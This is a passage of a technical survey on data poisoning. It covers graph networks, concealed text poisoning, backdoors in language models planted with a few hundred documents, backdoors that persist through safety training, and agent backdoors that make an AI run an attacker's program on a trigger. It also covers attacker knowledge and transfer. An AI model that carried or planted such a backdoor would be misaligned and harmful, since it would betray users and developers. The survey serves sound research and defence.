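The choice of links matters, since the simple attack had more information but did much less damage. On Citeseer, the poisoned network did worse than a classifier that ignores links. Another test suggests that the harm comes mainly from training on the poisoned graph. With a quarter of the links in Cora-ML changed, a network trained on the clean graph classified 83% of nodes correctly on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. A network trained on the poisoned graph classified only about 52% correctly on the clean one.

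Zügner and Günnemann wrote that the vast majority of attacks and defences "assume the data instances to be independent and continuous". Graphs break both assumptions, and graph research has since developed its own conventions. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) says that grey-box poisoning of the whole graph is the commonly used setting. Instead of ranking links, an attacker can give each possible edit a probability, optimise the probabilities within a budget, and then use them to draw whole edits at random. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses this approach and draws several graphs to test how well the attack works.

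Newer graph networks often use a language model to turn each node's text into features. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such systems against six attacks on links and three on text. The systems lost a smaller proportion of their accuracy than a baseline with simple text features, especially under heavy poisoning. Ma, Wang and Yan attribute this to the richer features, which carry more information about a node's class. One of their four data sets appeared after many of the language models, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers. Combining changes to links and text did more damage than either alone.

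### Swapping words

An attack on text has to get past human readers as well as affect the model. A nonsensical film review may attract attention, whereas spam doesn't have to make sense and fake clicks contain no text. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, set out to make a model misjudge any text containing a chosen phrase, using poisoned examples that don't contain the phrase. Searching the training data for the phrase would therefore not reveal them.

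The attacker starts with sentences that contain the phrase and carry the wrong label, then replaces one token at a time. To choose a replacement, the attacker simulates one training step on the poisoned data, which gives parameters $\theta'$, and computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$. Each token $w$ in the vocabulary then gets the score

$$e_w \cdot \nabla_{e_i} A(\theta').$$

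A low score means the swap should help the attacker. Since the gradient can misjudge the effect of swapping a whole token, the attacker tries the 50 lowest-scoring tokens and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. The attacker repeats this until no token of the phrase remains. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, they average gradients over several models.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They added 50 poison examples to 67,439 training examples, less than 0.1%, and none of the 50 named the James Bond film they targeted. The poisoned model labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the poison examples did name the film, the attack succeeded every time.

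Other tasks were harder to attack. After training on 50,000 online comments plus 150 concealed poison examples, a language model wrote something negative about a chosen phone in nearly 20% of samples. With up to 150 poison examples, some repeated, a translation system rendered the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time. The poison in the translation test was less concealed because it could include the word "coffee".

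Poison examples often read like broken English, but so do many genuine reviews. When Wallace and colleagues used a language model to rank the training sentences from least to most probable, the first 9% contained only 18 of the 50 poison examples.

### Generating poison from a learned space

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, avoid replacing individual words. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one of which turns a sentence into a vector while the other turns the vector back into a sentence. The attacker adds a fixed direction $\delta$ to the sentence's vector $z$ and rescales it to length 1:

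$$z' = \frac{z + \lambda\delta}{\lVert z + \lambda\delta \rVert}.$$

Decoding $z'$ gives a new sentence. The vector can move by any amount, and the decoder still produces whole words. The attacker relabels some of these sentences and adds them to the training data so that the victim model learns to associate the direction $\delta$ with the false label.

In one experiment on restaurant reviews, $\delta$ was the average vector of reviews containing the word "waitress", and in another it was the average vector of reviews containing "Asian". The attacker labelled positive reviews whose vectors had moved in that direction as negative. Poisoning as little as 1% of the training data strongly affected three language-model classifiers, with little change in their accuracy on ordinary reviews.

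Human judges called 96% of the original reviews natural, but only 61% of the generated "waitress" reviews and 29% of the "Asian" ones. The decoder also tended to change the subject, so a review praising the staff could turn into one about the food. The "waitress" reviews scored higher than the originals on an automatic measure of fluency, so such measures can't replace human readers.

Chan and colleagues also attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. At a 10% poisoning rate, the models gave the attacker's label at least 99% of the time. But in one test, a model trained on clean data already gave that label to 54.5% of the altered sentences. Moving the vector had probably changed the meaning of many of them, so "contradiction" may often have been correct. When the attacker wanted the opposite label, the clean model almost never gave it, so that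 result is much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

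## How are autoregressive language models poisoned?

Attackers can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with a few hundred poisoned documents. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, they needed about the same number even when the clean training text grew more than twentyfold. More complex behaviour seems to require far more poisoned data, and further training on clean data often weakens or removes a backdoor.

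### Three kinds of training data

Developers train a language model in stages, and an attacker can poison each one differently. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, where anyone can publish. Instruction tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. To poison the last two stages, an attacker needs access to smaller, more carefully checked data sets, for instance as a contractor who writes or rates answers.

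Some developers use the preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, the reward model minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies a similar loss directly to the language model. With either method, an attacker can swap the two answers whenever the prompt contains a trigger, so that training favours the worse answer only for those prompts.

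The trigger can be a way of writing instead of a fixed phrase. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic answers, to an instruction data set. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 40 examples, the model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to standard English changed comparatively little.

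These attacks are discrete, but they avoid the rounding problem because the attacker writes whole words from the start and usually computes no gradient. One exception is *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 attack that uses gradients to craft text from which a model learns a trigger that never appears in the training data. These attacks also require little knowledge of the victim. The attacker in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) knows neither the model's design nor how it splits text into tokens. The poison imitates conversations in five public chat formats, none of which the victim uses.

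### Why a few documents can be enough

For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, pretraining minimises

$$-\sum_t \log q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a document contains a trigger, every token after it is a separate training example of what should follow the trigger, so one long document can supply more than a thousand examples.

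If nobody else uses the trigger, clean text contains no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. For example, if a made-up phrase appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, a very simple model that predicts by counting will predict gibberish after the phrase with a probability of 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. But if the attacker wants to change what follows a common phrase that already appears in 10,000 clean documents, the 250 poisoned documents make up 2.4% of the cases. That share falls to about 0.12% if the corpus grows twentyfold.

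A neural network uses the same parameters for all its predictions instead of keeping separate counts, so training on clean text can gradually disturb what it has learned about a trigger. The counting model still suggests that the number of poisoned documents should matter for a rare trigger, while their share should matter for predictions about ordinary subjects.

### The same number at every size

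Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

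The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger, which researchers call a denial-of-service attack. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They measured the rise in perplexity, a score that is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

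The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts that show why "near-constant" is more accurate than "constant". With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

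The charts also suggest that 100 documents weren't enough because the backdoor took roughly that many or more to appear. In the runs with 250, it first appeared in the 2-billion-parameter model after training on roughly 110 of them, and in the smallest model after roughly 190. In the runs with 500, it appeared in all four models after about 100 to 125.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. A model with $N$ parameters trained on $20N$ tokens, and the poisoned share was therefore

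$$\frac{420{,}000}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}.$$

The table compares this share with the number of documents an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
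| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, attacking the largest model would take nearly 22 times as many poisoned documents as attacking the smallest.

### Number or share?

Researchers had previously measured the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and tested four attacks with 0.1% of the data poisoned. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or repeat a false fact. They also tested the gibberish attack with less poison and found that 0.001% was enough.

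These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. Every model in the earlier experiments trained on 100 billion tokens, so the share and the number of poisoned tokens rose together. Poisoning 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, clearly worked, while poisoning 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. The 420,000 tokens that worked in the later study lie between these figures, as do the 168,000 that failed. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents differed and the earlier study measured success after further training, but both studies fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens.

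The share does matter when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. Here the poison competes with clean text over the same predictions, like the attacker in the counting example who targets a common phrase.

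The measured exponent $a$ is surprising because it isn't a whole number. If the trained parameters depend smoothly on the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, a small share shifts them in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Since the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage should then grow with $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove, for a simplified regression problem, that a fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and the learner has to limit their influence. They offer the link to language models only as a hypothesis.

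### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. They varied how many training batches contained poison and how much of each batch was poisoned, so the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

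Putting more poisoned examples in each batch made the poisoning less efficient. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that one update on 500 examples can't replace several on 100. In an attack on a real corpus, a few hundred documents scattered among billions would almost never share a batch.

The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. In one of the German tests, every example in a batch was poisoned, and the attack worked well after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,100 examples. Most of these were probably redundant, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 would have been enough. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference, since checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end needed about the same number of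 batches.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They fitted a curve to the success rate for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a data set of $n$ examples:

$$\text{success} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the exact numbers mean little, but a hundredfold increase in data clearly had little effect on the number needed.

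Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

### What survives later training

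The two poisoning studies differ on how well a backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through instruction tuning and DPO, including training to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four attacks still worked, and the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. The trigger often made the model write incoherent text, but no more harmful text than an unpoisoned model wrote. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex response.

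The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly when training continued on clean text. When Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training, the backdoor almost vanished. Only 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor wouldn't know which examples to choose.

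In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in instruction data by poisoning 90 examples, 2% of those that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, cut that rate to nearly zero.

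These results suggest that a backdoor tends to disappear when later training covers the same behaviour. Safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but it doesn't cover producing gibberish after a strange phrase. An important exception is the 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, though the researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

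Poisoning a second stage of training can also protect a backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs, a model with 1.7 billion parameters always complied after DPO. When they poisoned only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, it complied 92.8% of the time, so most of the effect came from the preference data. They describe the two attacks as having the same total budget, but the percentages refer to data sets of different sizes. With PPO, poisoning either data set alone achieved little, but poisoning both worked on the larger models.

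Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches off a backdoor without removing it. The PPO result supports this, but the backdoor largely failed to return when they inserted a clean DPO stage between the poisoned instruction data and the poisoned reward model.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious behaviour tested so far. The attack targets an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer, and aims to make it download and run a program the attacker controls when the trigger appears. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave each one clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The behaviour survived all of these later stages.

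One study compared two kinds of poison. The first was conversations in which an assistant met a trigger and ran the attacker's command. The second was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. The documents worked much better. With 0.1% poison, the largest model ran the command in 92.7% of tests when trained on the documents and 3.2% when trained on the conversations. The trigger in these tests was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert it. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, the success rate with the documents was only 10.5%.

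A test counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An attacker may need only one success, but the resulting rates of 92.7% and 10.5% are higher than the chance that a single request goes wrong. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, they would correspond to success rates of about 8% and 0.35% per attempt.

The experiment doesn't extend the 250-document result to agents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% poison meant about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which had about as many tokens in total as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study. The success rate with the rare string fell to 1.4%. This was a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a success rate of only 0.8%, so the results are too noisy to locate a threshold. Hu and colleagues didn't test the more effective file-path trigger at these low rates.

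### Are larger models easier to poison?

Studies of model size disagree, partly because they hold different things fixed.

| Study | Poisoned data | Parameters | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 600 million–13 billion | Little, with the number of documents fixed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 604 million–7 billion | More prone to repeating its prompt; no clear pattern otherwise |
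| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6–4 billion | More vulnerable after all later training |
| Abbas and colleagues | Instructions | 1 and 3 billion | More vulnerable |

The broadest comparison is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). It covers 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, though the evidence for this trend was only suggestive for backdoors. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues also report that a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues found a model with 11 billion parameters more vulnerable than a small one to one attack and less vulnerable to another.

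If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, this could offset the diluting effect of their extra clean data. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. But when they changed only the amount of clean data, they found little dilution to offset.

The clearest evidence that larger models can retain less of a poison's effect comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They added short texts that favoured one company over another to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. All the models picked up the preference to a similar degree. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Poison made up the same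 share of each model's pretraining data, so the larger models had trained on more poisoned text and still lost more of its effect. The attack used no trigger, so ordinary text about the companies could counteract the poison.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false or biased claims. The gibberish attack, which produced the 250-document result, may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

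None of the pretraining experiments comes close to the size of today's leading models. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about one token in 24 million, compared with one in 620,000 for the largest model tested. No published study appears to have replicated the near-constant result above 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviour. In the tests on larger models, researchers poisoned only the fine-tuning data, so the results don't settle how much poisoned data an attack on a larger pretraining run would need.

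Larger runs also differ in their training stages. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their own large training runs and measure which ones persist.

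## How much must the attacker know?

An attacker who uses a model to compute each poison item usually needs a close copy of the victim's model. With a poor copy, the attack can lose most of its effect. An attacker who inserts a fixed pattern or false labels often needs no model.

### Why researchers assume full knowledge

Researchers use white-box studies to measure the worst case. Biggio and colleagues gave that reason for letting their attacker see the SVM's training data. They called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but added that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set instead. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, still defend white-box attacks as a worst-case benchmark, while accepting that real attackers often can't get such access.

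The argument has some force because model details don't always stay secret. For instance, an outsider can sometimes recover a linear forecaster's coefficients from its published forecasts, and a defence that depends on hiding the coefficients would then fail.

Some researchers object that a worst case is a poor guide to likely harm. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat, since most security-critical systems use proprietary models. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, criticise software libraries that test a model's robustness for not measuring risk, because the tests leave out how an organisation has deployed the model and what access an attacker would have. Their criticism is mainly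 of tools for test-time attacks, but it applies equally to white-box poisoning results.

White-box tests also can't show how much secrecy protects a model, because they give the attacker full knowledge. To measure that, researchers have to remove the knowledge one part at a time.

### Features, algorithm, instances and leverage

Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge and abilities with a scheme they call FAIL. The first three letters stand for knowledge of the model's features, the learning algorithm, and the training data (instances). The L stands for leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change. FAIL counts the trained parameters as part of the algorithm and treats getting past a defence as a separate constraint.

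If the victim trains from scratch, the model's parameters don't exist yet when the attacker makes the poison, so even a white-box attacker has to train a copy and hope that it behaves like the victim's model. In one image test, an attacker with the same data and network as the victim succeeded 78% of the time on the copy but 70% on the victim's model. Suciu and colleagues traced the gap to randomness in the training software.

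StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues, targets a single item without using false labels. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it and copies ten of its features, such as the permissions it requests, into each. The attacker adds these modified apps to the training data until a copy of the detector accepts the malicious app or they make up 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of modified apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the service that supplied the detector's labels. Where VirusTotal still considered the original app harmless, it also labeled the modified version harmless 89% of the time.

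The detector was a linear SVM with 545,333 features. The table shows the results of 1,717 attacks as percentages. The last column assumes that the attacker carries out every attack, including those that failed on the copy.

| What the attacker lacks | Worked on the attacker's copy | Worked on the victim | Would work if the attacker tried them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% of the features | 77 | 12 | 13 |
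| 80% of the features | 79 | 3 | 5 |
| The training algorithm | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| The SVM's settings | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| 90% of the training data | 69 | 27 | 27 |
| All of the training data | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Control over about 60% of the features | 32 | 32 | 32 |

(The attacker with none of the training data had a separate sample about half as large.)

Hiding features protected the detector by far the most. It also misled the attacker, who judged from a copy of the detector that more than three quarters of the attacks would work. Hiding the SVM's settings weakened the poison only slightly, and 48% of attacks could still succeed, but the attacker couldn't tell which ones and gave up on some that would have worked. The attacker who didn't know the training algorithm still trained a linear model, so the test doesn't show what happens when the victim uses a completely different kind of learner.

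On CIFAR-10 images, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew less. Success fell from 70% to 63% when the attacker could see only the central 39% of each image, to 65–67% with a different network design, and to 68% with 30% of the training data missing. The setting favored the attacker, who fed the poison in concentrated batches to a network that had already finished ordinary training.

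Knowing a system well helps an attacker little if they can change few of the features it uses. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker knew everything about the system but could change only the features that came from Twitter, and succeeded 6% of the time. In attacks on a system that predicts data breaches, an attacker with broad control over the features succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 5% for one with limited control.

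An attacker can also benefit from knowing the defence. The defence RONI discards training items that individually lower the model's accuracy. StingRay's attacker first tests each item on the copy and discards any that would noticeably lower accuracy. RONI found none of the poison in the malware attacks on which it finished running.

### When poison transfers

Poison transfers if it also works on a model other than the one on which the attacker designed it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a simple account of when this happens. Suppose the attacker moves a poison item a short distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's validation loss fastest. If $\hat g$ is the gradient of that loss for the surrogate and $g$ is the gradient for the victim, the victim's loss rises by about

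$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\phi, \qquad \cos\phi = \frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The size of $g$ depends only on the victim and measures its vulnerability. The cosine measures how well the two gradients align. It is 1 for a white-box attacker, so it is also the share of the white-box effect that the surrogate preserves. Demontis and colleagues also measure how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on different samples. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be optimising against a quirk of one sample.

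The least-squares example from the first section shows how much alignment can matter. The clean points are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and the attacker wants to lower the slope by moving the poison at $(2,-2)$. An attacker who knows only the clean point $(2,2)$ gets a cosine of 0.995 and loses almost none of the effect, while one who knows only $(1,1)$ gets 0.47 and loses more than half. Yet each knows half of the clean data and would fit the same line, $y = x$, before adding the poison. An attacker therefore can't judge how good a surrogate is for designing poison by how well it fits clean data.

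Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 training images and up to 125 poison points. They designed the poison on surrogate models, which were SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with either a strong or a weak penalty on large weights. Within each type of victim, those with a weak penalty were more vulnerable because their gradients were larger. The best surrogates generally had a penalty about as strong as the victim's, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm would still benefit from finding out how strong its penalty is. For test-time attacks, strongly penalised surrogates usually worked best, whatever the victim.

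Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quite robust to the transferred poison, as were neural networks when the poison came from strongly penalised linear models. The study never used a neural network as the surrogate for poisoning, so its results provide little evidence about transfer from one network to another. In a second test, on 300 photographs of faces, the strength of the surrogate's penalty made no clear difference.

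Some poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the victim itself. The formula's limit on surrogate damage, which follows from the fact that a cosine can't exceed 1, applies only to small changes in the poison. Over a longer search, a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a better local optimum. The results from Demontis and colleagues therefore show that the best-informed attacker doesn't always find the most damaging poison, although they describe white-box results as "empirical upper bounds" on the damage.

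Transfer is easier when both models learn much the same thing from the data, as in Mei and Zhu's attack on a topic model.

### Published attacks under one protocol

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran published attacks on image classifiers, first in settings close to the original ones and then with one change at a time. They ran 100 trials for each combination, with randomly chosen targets. Alongside feature collision, they tested three attacks:

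- Convex polytope, like the later bullseye polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives poison images the features of an image that contains the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.
- The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images to make their content harder to learn, then adds a small patch as the trigger.

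The table gives success rates in per cent. In the third column, the victim trains with stochastic gradient descent, a common optimiser, and randomly shifts and mirrors the images. In the last column, the attacker designs the poison on a different network architecture from the victim's.

| Attack | Original setting | Standard training | ResNet-18 victim | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
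| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | 88 | 16 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | 86 |

(The attacker and victim already had different architectures in the original clean-label setting, so its first and last figures are the same.)

The attacker's lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole last column. Feature collision also succeeded only 4% of the time in the test on ResNet-18, where the attacker apparently designed the poison on that same architecture, so its fall from 92% seems to come from a model that is harder to poison. The hidden-trigger attack gives a better estimate of how much knowing the architecture helps, since its success against a ResNet-18 was 18% when the attacker knew the architecture and 2% otherwise.

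Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a standard test in which the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. In the CIFAR-10 version, the victim starts from a network pretrained on other images and retrains its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the attacker's network and 8.5% when it used another architecture. Feature collision's success rate fell from 22% to 7%, though another table in the paper gives 16% and 3.5%. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 10.5%.

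For victims trained from scratch, gradient matching did best on CIFAR-10, while bullseye polytope beat it on TinyImageNet by 44% to 32%. On CIFAR-10, poison made with gradient matching on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against another ResNet-18, 25% against a MobileNetV2 and 8% against a VGG11. Poison made for one network therefore often fails on another. These results don't show exactly how much of the drop comes from the mismatch, because the victim changes along with the attacker's knowledge and there are no white-box results for MobileNetV2 or VGG11.

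Designing the poison on several networks at once recovers much of the loss. With 100 poison images, feature collision succeeded 59% of the time on the attacker's own network and 5% on the others. Using several networks lowered the first figure to 40% and raised the second to 33%. With 250 poison images, it raised success on the others from 17% to 69%. But all the poison comes from one class, which has 250 training images, so this attacker altered the entire class. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't list the networks the attacker used, so it's unclear how different they were from the victims' networks.

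### Making a model forget

*PACOL*, by Liu and Ditzler (2023), describes an attack on continual learners, which learn tasks one after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. The attacker alters images in the fourth and fifth tasks to make the learner forget the first task faster. The method is a form of gradient matching in which each altered image keeps its correct label but produces nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled image from the first task.

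Liu and Ditzler keep the victim fixed and vary only the attacker. The white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the first task's data. The grey-box attacker knows the network design but has neither, and the black-box attacker doesn't know the design either. The grey-box and black-box attackers each train a surrogate on a separate sample of data from the first task. All three attackers can edit the later tasks' training data.

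The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim lost on the first task when 5% of the data in the fourth and fifth tasks was poison. EWC, online EWC and SI protect the weights most important to earlier tasks, while replay trains on generated imitations of old data. The last column is for a simpler attack, which inserts mislabelled images from the first task.

| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Mislabelled images |
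|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 64.8 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated digits | 54.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 33.1 |
| Replay, rotated digits | 93.3 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 76.7 |
| Replay, house numbers | 71.0 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 56.3 |
| Replay, pairs of digits | 87.1 | 21.5 | 20.4 | 23.5 | 82.9 |

On the rotated digits, the black-box attack had 45% to 64% of the white-box attack's effect. In the last two rows, the black-box attack did slightly more damage, although Liu and Ditzler report that white-box attacks did the most damage. The differences are small compared with the margins of error, so knowing the model may not have mattered in those rows.

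Mislabelled images did far more damage than the white-box attack in every row, and an attacker needs no model to make them, but they are easier to find. In a test on two digits with 1% poison, a filter that removed the 5% of images furthest from their class's average caught 98% of the mislabelled images and 8% of PACOL's.

### Attacks that need no model

How much an attacker must know depends largely on whether they use a model to compute each poison item. Backdoor attacks can work either way. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses a fixed patch at test time, but the attacker optimises every poison image on a particular network, and the attack barely worked on a different one. The basic backdoor, as in the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, requires no knowledge of the model or the training data. Zhao and colleagues call such attacks "heuristic-based" because they follow simple rules,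 and cite a 2018 experiment in which changing one pixel per image was enough to plant a backdoor.

The clean-label backdoor shows that an attack that uses a little optimisation on one model can still work on another. The attacker used a network to distort the images but added the same patch to all of them, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time on a different architecture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the patch with the one from the hidden-trigger attack, success fell to 2%. Halving the allowed change to each pixel cut success to 10%.

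Attackers who work without a model usually need more control over something else. They may have to assign false labels, leave a visible mark in the data, or add the trigger to inputs after deployment. Autoregressive noise can make images unlearnable without a surrogate model, but it has to cover nearly the whole training set. Attackers need less control to poison a language model during pretraining, since they can publish text without seeing the model and may need only about 250 documents for a simple backdoor.

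Attacks from 2025 and 2026 fall on both sides of this divide. The agent backdoor by Hu and colleagues uses ordinary-looking documents, while IndirectAD (an attack on recommenders) and TDBA (a delayed forecasting backdoor) rely on surrogates. In IndirectAD and TDBA, the attackers don't know the victim's model but still see much of its data.

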